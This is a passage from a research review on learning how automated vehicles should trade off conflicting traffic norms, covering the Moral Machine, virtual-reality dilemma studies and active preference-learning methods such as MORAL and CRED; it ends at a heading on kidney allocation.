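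*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) assigns probabilities to uncertain behavior. In its example, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk 25 meters ahead, and some of them may step into the road. The four possible outcomes have probabilities from 0.98 down to 0.001, so each path the car could take has a range of possible violation scores. A video can show only one of these outcomes, and someone who sees the car drive quickly past the group without incident may judge its driving differently from someone who sees a pedestrian step out.

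### Conflicts created by the options

A scene contains a conflict if every trajectory the car could follow breaks some rule. The two drives shown as options on the screen conflict if both break a rule, which can happen even in a scene where the car could have kept every rule.

The Reasonable Crowd dataset must contain cases like this. About 4% of its 576 drives, or roughly 23, broke no rule, and a scenario with even one such drive has no conflict under the 14 rules. If each of those drives belongs to a different scenario, they alone show that a quarter of the 92 scenarios have no conflict. The true share is probably much higher, because none of the 14 rules requires the car to make progress. In many scenarios the car could probably have kept every rule by slowing down and waiting, as long as the fixed traffic didn't run into it. The judges presumably expected the car to make progress, so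 they may have been weighing a norm that nobody had scored.

One example from Chang and colleagues would make a misleading question for a judge. A car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. In one run it fails to yield and the two collide. In another it swerves to avoid the collision and leaves the drivable area. A judge comparing the two videos would seem to be deciding whether crashing is worse than leaving the drivable area, but a car that yielded in time might have avoided both.

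Asking people to choose between A and B can still be informative when a better option C was available. If a person judges options by adding up weighted penalties, their preference between A and B doesn't depend on C. For example, someone who would rather hit a car than a pedestrian reveals something about their priorities even if the driver could have stopped. Researchers can therefore ask about pairs of rules that hardly ever conflict on the road, which is a big advantage over using driving logs.

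But Helou and colleagues asked which driving was more reasonable, and people may judge a driver partly by what the driver could have done instead. Crossing a solid line looks impatient if the driver could have waited a few seconds, but sensible if waiting meant a collision, so the available alternatives might change whether the same drive wins a comparison. Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same two maneuvers in two versions of a scene, one with room to stop and one without, and checking whether the votes change.

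They could also check for a better option before asking anyone. A simulator has the exact position of every car and line, so a search for compliant trajectories would avoid the perception errors that affect searches of real logs. The pass/fail test by Xiao and colleagues could help, but it fails a drive even if the alternative is only slightly better, and it relies on a ranking of the rules. Someone trying to learn that ranking should discard a scene only if the search finds a trajectory that keeps every rule.

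Another approach starts with rules that contradict each other. In *DriveCombo*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took traffic rules from five countries and labeled each as requiring, forbidding or permitting an action. They paired rules that require an action with rules that forbid it, used a language model to check that both could apply at once, and built the scenes in a simulator. If both rules do apply, the conflict is in the scene and no choice of options can remove it. However, some of these pairs may be a rule and its exception. For speed limits, the method counts any two rules that no single speed can satisfy as a conflict. A minimum of 110 km/h on expressways and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog would qualify, but the fog rule is surely meant to override the other.

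Ma and colleagues took the correct answer to each conflict question from a fixed order of priorities rather than asking drivers to set them. The order begins with pedestrian safety, making way for emergency vehicles, and directions from someone at the scene, such as a police officer. They cite Chinese traffic law for this order and apply it to all five countries. When 30 drivers answered a sample of the benchmark's questions, they chose the intended answer more than 98% of the time. The drivers may share these priorities, but the other options may also have been easy to rule out, because each question had one correct option and three that a language model had written to be wrong.

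## The Moral Machine and its invented crashes

Ma and colleagues checked their order of priorities with only 30 drivers. The largest collection of posed dilemmas about driving comes from the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

In every scene, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and it will kill somebody either way. In one scene, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer.

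### How a program generated the crashes

A session had 13 scenes. Twelve tested six differences between the possible victims, two scenes for each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low social status, and female or male. The thirteenth was a random mixture. In every scene, the program also randomly chose which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians had a green signal, a red one or none. These last three settings combine in 18 ways, which with 1,421,927 possible casts of characters makes 25,594,686 different scenes.

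Real crashes would be a poor source of the same information, even if there were enough of them. Suppose the younger group crosses on red in nine crashes out of ten, and drivers always spare the younger group regardless of the signal. In a record of these crashes, the group crossing on red would survive 90% of the time, which would look like a preference for sparing jaywalkers. If a program instead decided by coin toss which group had the green signal, the younger group would cross on red only half the time. The group crossing on red would then survive 50% of the time, and the false preference would disappear.

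Because the program assigned the factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each with a simple subtraction. For the signal, it is

effect = P(spared, if crossing on green) − P(spared, if crossing on red).

They used only scenes in which two groups of pedestrians had opposite signals, since passengers can't jaywalk. For most other factors they used all the scenes and gave more weight to the kinds the program showed less often.

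### What people chose

The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, this means people spared the younger group in about 74.5% of choices and the older group in 25.5%. The smallest of the nine effects, 0.06, was for staying on course, which people preferred about 53% of the time.

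Sparing pedestrians who cross lawfully came fourth, just ahead of sparing people of higher status. In Awad and colleagues' charts for individual countries, this effect mostly lies between about 0.1 and 0.45, which means the lawful group survived in roughly 55% to 73% of choices. The effect was larger in richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law.

The signal is the closest the Moral Machine comes to a traffic norm, but the pedestrian breaks it and the car doesn't. The effect shows how much protection people think a pedestrian should lose by crossing on red, not whether a car should cross a solid line to get past a truck. Every scene is a norm conflict by Kasenberg's definition, because no trajectory spares everyone. But in most scenes the car breaks the same norm whatever it does, and people are choosing who gets hurt.

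The size of an effect also depends on which other differences appear in the scenes. Suppose someone ranks species first, then number, age and the signal, and never makes an exception. In the age scenes both groups are human and equally large, so they always spare the younger group, and the effect of age is 1. But the signal can decide only the scenes about status, fitness and gender, which are three of the six kinds, so its effect is 0.5. Age therefore looks twice as important as the signal, though it is only one place higher in the ranking.

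Awad and colleagues acknowledge something similar. They later added a few scenes in which the groups were alike, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expect that if such scenes had been as common as the others, the effect of age and the four other effects that depend on who the victims are would have halved, while the effect of lawful crossing would have grown. The effect of age would then have been about 0.25, and the effect of lawful crossing might well have exceeded it.

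An average can't show how people differ either. If everyone spared the young in three choices out of four, the effect would be about the same as if half of them always spared the young and the other half tossed a coin. Thirteen answers, only two of them from scenes about age, are too few to tell which kind of person a visitor is.

The visitors were also volunteers. About 70% of those who gave their gender were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, and found that only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed much. Reweighting corrects for those four traits, but not for any difference between, say, young men who enjoy moral puzzles and other young men.

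### The option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that the car should ignore age and gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. About half had to pick which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

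These results are compatible. Someone who gives a woman's life a weight of 1.01 and a man's a weight of 1 will save the woman every time when forced to choose, but may still not want a car to do the same. A forced choice shows which weight is larger but not by how much. It also can't show that a person leaves a pair unranked, as a rulebook may.

Awad and colleagues replied that visitors who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and chosen by another feature of the scene. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options were to kill one group and save the other, but the third did not mention killing, which made it more attractive.

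Bigman and Gray had partly addressed the wording in a second study, with 843 Americans. Its third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This option remained popular, with 92.6% choosing it for gender and 84.7% for status. But as Awad and colleagues point out, on half of the questions support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

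Lawful crossing was one of the questions where the answer changed. In the first study, the most common answer was to treat lawful and unlawful pedestrians equally. In the second, 53.1% wanted the car to spare the law-abiding. The wording may not be the only reason, because the first study used samples chosen to resemble the two countries' populations and the second used volunteers from an online marketplace. Still, it is hard to build a priority into a car when a majority supports it in one study but not in the other.

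Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor after their session, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most visitors still favored humans, larger groups, the young and lawful pedestrians. For social status, the most common setting was equality, although the same visitors' choices had favored people of higher status. This is useful evidence, but each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices. Anyone who moved it only a little would end up close to those choices, so some of the agreement came from the starting positions.

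Researchers now use the Moral Machine's averages as a standard for AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on 10,000 such scenes and scores each model by the distance between its nine effects and the human ones. A model that treated men and women exactly the same, as nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted, would score worse for it. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) instead has people discuss a similar dilemma with a third option, a rule that treats all lives equally by choosing at random.

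### Certain deaths and uncertain risks

Julian De Freitas and colleagues have objected that real crashes rarely offer a choice between two certain outcomes. A driver whose brakes fail doesn't know who will die, and may not know whether anyone will. In the Moral Machine's scenes, the car identifies every character and predicts every death with 100% certainty. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the project's creators admit this limitation. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

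They also answer the complaint that such crashes are rare. They argue that nobody knows how often these dilemmas happen, because drivers who die can't report one and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that people need to agree in advance on what a car should do, however rare the cases are. This is a fair answer about rarity, and it applies to norm conflicts in general. It doesn't help with uncertainty, because when a car can only estimate the probabilities, deciding what it should do requires more information about people's priorities than which of two deaths they consider worse.

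*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that must either kill a dog, almost certainly, or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. If penalties add up, the car should take the risk only if injuring a person has less than 20 times the weight of killing a dog. The Moral Machine found that most people would rather kill a dog than a person. This tells us that they give a person's death more weight than a dog's, but not whether they give a person's injury more than 20 times the weight of a dog's death.

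Researchers can estimate such ratios by varying the risks. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, describes a series of four experiments that did this, with 94 to 276 participants each. People generally tried to minimize total harm, but did so less when the risk to the driver was higher and more when the risk to the pedestrians was lower.

### Driving in virtual reality

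Moral Machine visitors see the street from above and can take as long as they like to answer. They might answer differently if they were in the scene. According to *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as the passenger were the least willing.

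Sütfeld and colleagues used virtual reality headsets to put 105 people in the driver's seat of a car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared ahead, one in each lane, and participants had to choose which to hit. The program drew each pair at random from a range of objects, animals and people. Each participant made nine choices with plenty of time and nine under severe time pressure.

The researchers then compared two models for predicting the choices. One gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", and predicted the choice from the difference between the two numbers, using the same kind of logistic regression that Helou and colleagues used for violation scores. The other, more complicated model had a separate term for every possible pair of obstacles. The simple model described the choices well, so one number per obstacle seems to be enough for scenes like these.

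Time pressure made the choices less consistent. To a learner, this looks exactly like a change in weights. Suppose drivers with plenty of time spare a child rather than an adult in 95% of choices, and hurried drivers do so in 80%. In logistic regression, the gap between the values placed on the child and the adult is the logarithm of the odds, which falls from ln(95/5) = 2.9 to ln(80/20) = 1.4. A learner that ignored the time limit would conclude that the difference matters about half as much to hurried drivers, when they may only have had less time to steer.

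In a larger study of 189 participants, Faulhaber and colleagues (2019) varied the number and age of the pedestrians and whether they were on the street or the sidewalk. As Pucci and Gagliardi summarize it, people again minimized the total harm and spared the young over the old. They were more willing to sacrifice themselves when this would save at least five others. The pedestrians' location had little effect, although it is the factor closest to a traffic norm, since cars aren't supposed to drive on sidewalks. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) read the virtual-reality research slightly differently in *Goodness behind a wheel*, and say that sidewalks and crosswalks can affect whom people are willing to sacrifice.

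*How does the method change what we measure?* tested immersion most directly, by presenting the same driving dilemmas in different formats. Two groups of 85 and 93 people judged the dilemmas as text or as realistic street scenes, with a headset or on an ordinary screen. In their review, Pucci and Gagliardi report that format made very little difference, but that time pressure made people less likely to minimize total harm. In another study they reviewed, with 60 participants, time pressure made people more willing to sacrifice themselves.

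Immersion has a much larger effect in a dilemma where pushing a stranger off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In one experiment that Sütfeld and colleagues describe, about 10% of people endorsed pushing when they read about it, but up to 70% pushed in virtual reality. The effect may be larger because pushing a person feels different from ticking a box, whereas turning a steering wheel feels much like clicking on a picture of a car. Results from one kind of dilemma may therefore be a poor guide to another.

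In a small study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. In one version, they could hit either one pedestrian or five, and only 43% hit the one. In the other, they could hit five pedestrians or nobody, and 37.5% hit the five. Eye tracking showed that the drivers looked left and right less often during the critical moments, so many of them probably didn't notice the alternative. A learner that treated these drives as considered choices would infer that some people prefer hitting five pedestrians to hitting none.

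The pedestrians in these choices were drawings or computer graphics, and everyone who took part knew that nobody would get hurt. A headset makes a street look more real, but the driver still risks nothing and harms nobody, unlike in experiments where a person or an animal may suffer. People answer consistently across text, screen and headset, but all three crashes are pretend, and the answers could all differ in the same way from what people would do in a real one.

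### Ordinary traffic and the yellow light

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that mundane decisions about speed, distance and yielding matter more than dramatic crashes. Cars make these decisions all the time, and a bad one can lead to an emergency. Awad and colleagues agree that cases where harm is possible but not certain are more common, and say that cars will have to decide how to divide the risk. But they didn't include such cases in the Moral Machine, so it can't show how people would divide that risk.

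Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, applied a similar random design to everyday driving. They asked 274 philosophers to read two short stories each and rate the driver's action from 1 to 10. In one story, a parent who is late for the school run comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, either stops or speeds up to beat the red, and either gets the child to school on time or has a minor accident. Obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 2.73 points on average, compared with about 2.1 for good character and 1.08 for avoiding an accident.

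The newer study by Cecchini and colleagues contradicts this. They gave the same two stories, slightly adapted, to 457 professional ethicists, some as text and some as video. Readers rated drivers who kept the rule 1.37 points lower than those who broke it, while viewers rated them 1.66 points higher. The readers' result is surprising because the 2025 readers, who were also academics, had rated drivers who kept the rule much higher. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but say they have no compelling explanation. For now, the text version is poor evidence of how much people value traffic rules.

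| Gain in rating, out of 10 | Text, 2025 | Text, 2026 | Video, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | about 2.1 | 1.06 | 3.72 |
| Keeping the rule | 2.73 | −1.37 | 1.66 |
| No accident | 1.08 | 1.97 | 0.13 |

Cecchini and colleagues also showed videos of five stories to 146 students in a room with a 360-degree screen. Ratings were about 0.9 points higher when the driver kept the rule and about 3 points higher when the driver had good character. This time, they left out the stories in which everything was good or everything was bad. As a result, good drivers broke the rule in two thirds of the remaining combinations and bad drivers kept it in two thirds. The factors were therefore correlated again, and separating their effects requires a statistical adjustment that assumes the effects add up.

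Mundane scenes don't necessarily contain norm conflicts either. The parent at the yellow light can stop and be late, and whether an accident follows depends on the script. Raters also judge the whole story, and they may find an abusive parent so repellent that they hardly notice the traffic light. The ratings show that people care somewhat about traffic rules, but they don't show which rule should give way when two conflict.

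The Moral Machine's method could do that job with different scenes. A program could draw the street with the parked truck, varying whether the center line is solid or broken, whether the truck will stay for 10 seconds, a minute or ten minutes, how far away the cyclist is, and how much room the car would leave when passing. With three cyclist distances and three amounts of room, that makes 54 scenes. For each scene, people could choose waiting, crossing, or "either is fine". Comparing solid-line scenes that differ only in the length of the stop would show how long a delay people think justifies crossing the line, and the "either is fine" answers would show which cases they are happy to leave unranked.

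## Combining demonstrations with chosen questions

Asking one person about all 54 versions of the street with the parked truck would waste most of the questions. Someone who would wait ten minutes rather than cross the solid line would surely also wait ten seconds, so the first answer makes the second question unnecessary. A program can skip such questions by choosing each one based on earlier answers, which is called active querying. It can save more of people's time by first learning the norms from demonstrations and then asking only how to trade them off. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that does both.

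MORAL grew out of a smaller experiment in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021), which trained a simulated robot in a burning warehouse. The robot learned from ten human demonstrations to pick up lost workers. It also received a hand-written reward for time spent on a particular tile, which could stand for fighting the fire. Peschl had to set the balance between the two by hand, and pointed out that norms in real demonstrations may conflict. MORAL instead uses a person's answers to set the balance.

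### How MORAL works

MORAL needs a separate set of demonstrations from each demonstrator, such as one driver who is strict about the solid line and another who hates to be late. For each of them, it runs adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a contest between two neural networks. One network controls a simulated agent, and the other learns to tell the agent's actions from the demonstrator's. The agent earns more reward the more its actions look like the demonstrator's, so it gradually learns to imitate them. The other network's estimate that action a in state s came from the demonstrator is

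D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take that action. The function f gives high scores to actions that suit the demonstrator's aims, and MORAL keeps it as that demonstrator's reward. It divides each reward by the total that the imitating agent earns, so that the rewards are on similar scales. A designer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

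The combined reward is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ and so on, with unknown weights. MORAL begins with a belief that spreads probability evenly over all weights that are not negative and whose squares add up to at most 1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Average the weights over the current belief, and train an agent for a while on the resulting reward.
2. During this training, draw random pairs of the agent's trajectories and keep the pair that would make the best question.
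3. Ask a person which of the two trajectories is better.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule.

The update assumes that people choose according to the logistic formula that Helou and colleagues fitted to their crowd's choices. A surprising answer therefore shifts the belief without ruling anything out.

### Choosing the next question

To score a pair of trajectories A and B, MORAL works out how much of its current belief each answer would remove, and takes the smaller amount. It asks about the pair with the highest score:

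max over pairs (A, B) of min( E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] )

E stands for the average over the current belief about the weights w. The two averages always add up to 1, so the score is at most 0.5, which it reaches when both answers are equally likely. The score is zero when one answer is certain.

Take two norms, staying off the wrong side of the line and avoiding delay. Let each second over the line have weight w and each second of delay have weight 1 − w, where w could be anything from 0 to 1. A person who makes no mistakes will prefer waiting 10 seconds to crossing for 10 seconds if

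10(1 − w) < 10w,

which means that w is above 0.5. Four possible questions score as follows:

| Question | Person waits if | Score at first | Score once w is known to be above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 10 seconds, or cross for 10? | w > 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wait 9 seconds, or cross for 3? | w > 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Wait 3 seconds, or cross for 9? | w > 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Cross for 3 seconds, or wait 10 and then cross for 3 anyway? | Never | 0 | 0 |

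The program should start with the top-row question, because either answer halves the range of possible weights. If the person chooses to wait, w lies between 0.5 and 1, and asking them to choose between 9 seconds of waiting and 3 of crossing halves the range again. Seven such answers narrow w to a range of less than 0.01. The bottom-row question is never informative, because no weights could make the pointless wait worthwhile.

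Most moments in a driving log like the 1,000 invented drives resemble that bottom row, because every value of w predicts the same choice. A learner with only a log can't choose which situations it sees, and nearly all of them provide no information about w.

Asking well-chosen questions could save a lot of time. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Ten norms have 3,628,800 possible strict orders, and 22 well-chosen comparisons are always enough to find the right one if the person makes no mistakes. A learner that waited for conflicts on the road would need about 127 of them, or 12,700 hours of driving at the rate assumed earlier. If people gave the wrong answer one time in five, each answer would carry only about 0.28 bits, and the number of questions would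 rise to nearly 80. At half a minute each, they would still take less than an hour.

### Questions that people can answer

MORAL's formula gives the highest possible score to a useless question, one where A and B are the same trajectory, because each answer then has a probability of one half. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this for a closely related formula in *Asking Easy Questions*. Nearly identical options are also a problem. If a car might merge at any speed from 20 to 30 mph, a program designed only to split the range in half could ask whether you prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph.

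Their remedy is to score a question by its information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the answer, and the second is how unsure a person with known weights would be. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0. The question about waiting or crossing for 10 seconds scores 1 − 0 = 1, because the program can't predict the answer but the person can easily give it.

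Bıyık and colleagues tested both formulas with 15 people on simulated tasks, including driving, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each formula and found the information-gain questions easier. In the simulated tasks, people also preferred the behavior the program learned from those questions.

The flaw probably affects MORAL less than the formula suggests, because MORAL picks from random pairs of trajectories, and the two in a pair will seldom be identical. The appendix to *MORAL* also gives a simplified formula for updating the belief, in which the probability of preferring A is the smaller of 1 and exp(w · (r(A) − r(B))), where r is a trajectory's list of total rewards. Under that formula, comparing identical trajectories would remove nothing, so scoring the questions with it too would solve the problem.

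People could also have the option to say that they can't decide. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, an "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) suggests that such answers may help much more when a program chooses the questions than when the questions are random.

Theory and simulation also support collecting demonstrations before asking any questions, as MORAL does. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2020 that this order is the most informative, since a demonstration gives a rough idea of everything at once and a question can then settle a detail. In the simulations in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), a program that started from a model of human driving found a suitable driving style in its first round of questions, while one that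 started from nothing took about 60 rounds to do as well. However, simulated drivers answered the questions, and the program was learning a driving style rather than which rules to break.

### The emergency and delivery experiments

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in two grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square. Programs, not people, supplied both the demonstrations and the answers.

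In the emergency world, six lost people are scattered over a grid of 36 squares, and one corner holds a fire extinguisher. The agent has 75 steps and earns a hand-written reward for each one it spends at the extinguisher. It learned the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations. The simulated person always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and considered time at the extinguisher only when both saved the same number. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps at the extinguisher. Ten questions were enough for it to save everyone consistently, but it spent less time at the extinguisher.

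The main baseline was deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. It trains a single reward network on comparisons alone. With 1,000 questions, the trained agent saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher.

The delivery world has 256 squares, with 12 parcels to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has only 50 steps, so it can't do everything. One demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned tiles, and both avoided the vases. The demonstrations therefore conflicted and did not show how to divide the time. Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL with many target ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning, using 25 questions each time, and most of the resulting agents came very close to the ratio the simulated person wanted.

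That simulated person judged a trajectory only by the proportions of the three activities. If the target was 3:1:1, it preferred three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned to nine, four and four, which no real customer would. The agents still kept working, because MORAL's reward goes up with every task completed. The test does at least show that MORAL can cope with someone who doesn't choose by adding up weighted rewards, even though its formula assumes that people do.

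In the delivery world, the baseline did worse than MORAL despite having 5,000 questions, and for two of the three target ratios tested it didn't learn to avoid vases. But MORAL had demonstrations and a hand-written delivery reward, which the baseline lacked. The simulated person in the baseline's runs also preferred whichever trajectory came closer to MORAL's average results, so the baseline was being trained to match those results. The gap between 25 questions and thousands therefore mostly reflects the value of knowing the norms in advance.

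Comparing chosen questions with random ones gives better evidence for active querying. The agent's behavior came closer to the target ratios as the number of chosen questions rose to 50, whereas 50 random questions gave a worse result than 25. Chosen questions kept a slight advantage even when the simulated person gave random answers to 30% of them but answered all the randomly selected questions reliably. Real people may be harder to learn from, since their answers can also change over time.

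### One weight for each demonstrator

In another test, the simulated person always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent nevertheless broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators had avoided them and MORAL doesn't allow negative weights. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious answers, provided that every demonstrator behaves safely.

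The same feature could prevent people from correcting a bad habit. If every demonstrator tailgates, every learned reward will favor tailgating, and so will any mixture of them. Even if a person chose the trajectory with the larger following distance in every question, the car would probably still follow too closely.

MORAL gives a weight to each demonstrator and to the hand-written task reward, but not to each norm. In the delivery world, agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases, since the hand-written reward ignores vases. Someone who wanted many deliveries and no broken vases could not specify that through the weights. A real driver follows dozens of norms, so weighting that driver's reward would determine whose driving to copy, but not whether keeping to the solid line matters more than leaving a cyclist room. To learn that, MORAL would need demonstrators who each specialize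 in one norm, or a separate reward for each rule.

### Absolute priorities and unfamiliar situations

In the emergency world, the simulated person ranked saving people strictly above fighting the fire. As with the capped scores for the broken-down vehicle, a weighted sum can reproduce that order only because there is a limit, in this case 75 time steps. If the learned reward counts the people saved, any weight above 75 steps per person gives the same answers as a strict priority, so the learner can't distinguish the two by asking questions. Without a time limit, no fixed weight would be enough. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* accordingly treats weighted sums as the special case in which all rules have equal rank.

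MORAL's questions are also limited to conflicts that its simulator can produce and its current agent runs into. If the simulator has no ambulances, no question will be about making way for one. If the agent has learned to stay well behind parked trucks, few of its trajectories will cross the line, and questions about crossing may never come up. Peschl and colleagues encourage the agent to vary its behavior, but acknowledge that it can still get stuck, and suggest using a separate agent to explore.

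The grid worlds have no equivalent of speed, or of other drivers who react to what the agent does. Peschl and colleagues found that training a new agent on the learned rewards gave worse results, which indicates that the rewards partly depend on the situations the imitating agent had visited. If the demonstrations contain few norm conflicts, the rewards haven't had much testing in conflicts and may be least reliable there, where a learner of priorities needs them most.

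### Designing the scene as well as the question

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gets around part of this problem by letting the program redesign the scene. In one task, a delivery robot has to learn which surfaces to avoid. If the shortest route has no asphalt, a robot that avoids asphalt and a robot that ignores surface type will both take it, so comparing them reveals nothing. If the program changes that route to asphalt, the two robots take different routes and a person can say which is right. The program has in effect created a conflict between taking the shortest route and avoiding asphalt, which the robot could do together on the original map.

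CRED draws several possible sets of weights from its current belief and works out the best trajectory for each. It then looks for the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain, and an outer search repeats this in different scenes. Tung and colleagues compared it with a program that stayed in one scene and drew its trajectories from an agent trained on the average weights. In simulations, the one-scene program stopped finding informative questions after about eight rounds. The correlation between its estimated rewards and the true ones leveled off at around 0.6, while CRED's reached 0.91 to 0.998, depending on the task. MORAL gets its trajectories in much the same way as the one-scene program, although its grid worlds change from one episode to the next.

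They then tried the methods on 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each method:

| Median correlation with the true rewards | CRED | Random scenes | One scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a cluttered table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery over different surfaces | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

This is the strongest recent evidence that designed conflicts help a program learn trade-offs from real people, and the participants also found CRED's questions less tiring. But Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping off asphalt roads, so that they had a right answer to measure against. The study shows that six questions can recover a preference someone has just been given. People who have to work out their own priorities may answer less consistently.

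### Questions about formal driving rules

Earlier driving studies give some idea of how many questions people will tolerate. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car, and about 70 were enough for the car to drive sensibly. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that comparing even fifty pairs could be overwhelming. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore used active querying to ask fewer questions while keeping the car within the traffic rules.

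Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, improved the step that turns answers into weights. They write the rules as temporal-logic formulas and give each rule a score r, which is positive if the trajectory keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Two rules that must both hold have the joint score

min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂).

The weights are positive, so they can't turn a negative score into a positive one. A trajectory that breaks a rule therefore can never outrank one that follows every rule, however people answer the questions.

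In a dilemma, every trajectory breaks some rule, so this guarantee no longer helps. The formula then scores each trajectory only by its worst weighted violation. With equal weights, a trajectory that breaks two rules by 2 each scores −2, which ranks above the −3 of a trajectory that breaks one rule by 3 and keeps the other. Adding up the violations would reverse the ranking, because the totals are 4 and 3. A designer who chooses between the two formulas therefore settles part of the priorities before asking anyone a question.

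The experiments used existing data instead of live questions. A simulated robot learned from five comparisons of routes, and reversing a single answer changed the route it planned. Weights learned from three Formula 1 races at Monza correctly ordered 82% of the pairs of finishers in the 2025 race, about the same as weights found by random search.

A program's formula may be unable to represent a person's answers, however many questions the program asks. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions and four trajectories. There are 24 ways to rank the trajectories, but changing the formula's weights produces only seven. Writing the formula twice, joined by "or", doesn't change its logical meaning but makes all 24 possible, because each copy has its own weights. Weighted sums have a similar limit. As weight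 shifts from one norm to another, each of the six pairs of trajectories can change places at most once, so a sum of two norms also allows at most seven rankings. If a person's true ranking is not among the rankings allowed, a learner that assumes it is will treat some sincere answers as mistakes.

### Telling people what the robot doesn't know

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) connects demonstrations and questions more closely than MORAL does. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The program uses variation in the demonstrations to identify features (measurable aspects of the task, such as distance from a person) that the demonstrator neglected. It discards its estimates for those features, because careless demonstrations can produce wrong estimates rather than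 none, and this steers its questions toward them. In simulations, the method performed 13% better than standard active querying after five questions. If every demonstrator followed a norm without effort, the program would presumably count it as well taught, even if its priority were unknown.

The program can also tell people which feature it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on it. In a study with 12 people, both discarding the bad estimates and giving these explanations improved the learned rewards, although the researchers had given the program the correct list of neglected features.

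The explanations have a drawback for learning priorities. If people consider only the distance from a person, their answers show that they prefer more distance, but not how much of anything else they would give up for it. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned rewards improved over the first few questions and then got worse. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unclear about, but another was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

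## When moral answers change: kidney allocation

Active querying assumes that a person's priorities stay the same while a program learns them. Each question builds on earlier answers, so an answer the person would no longer give can mislead the program. Some of the best evidence on whether moral priorities are stable comes from studies outside traffic that ask people which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

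### One kidney and two patients

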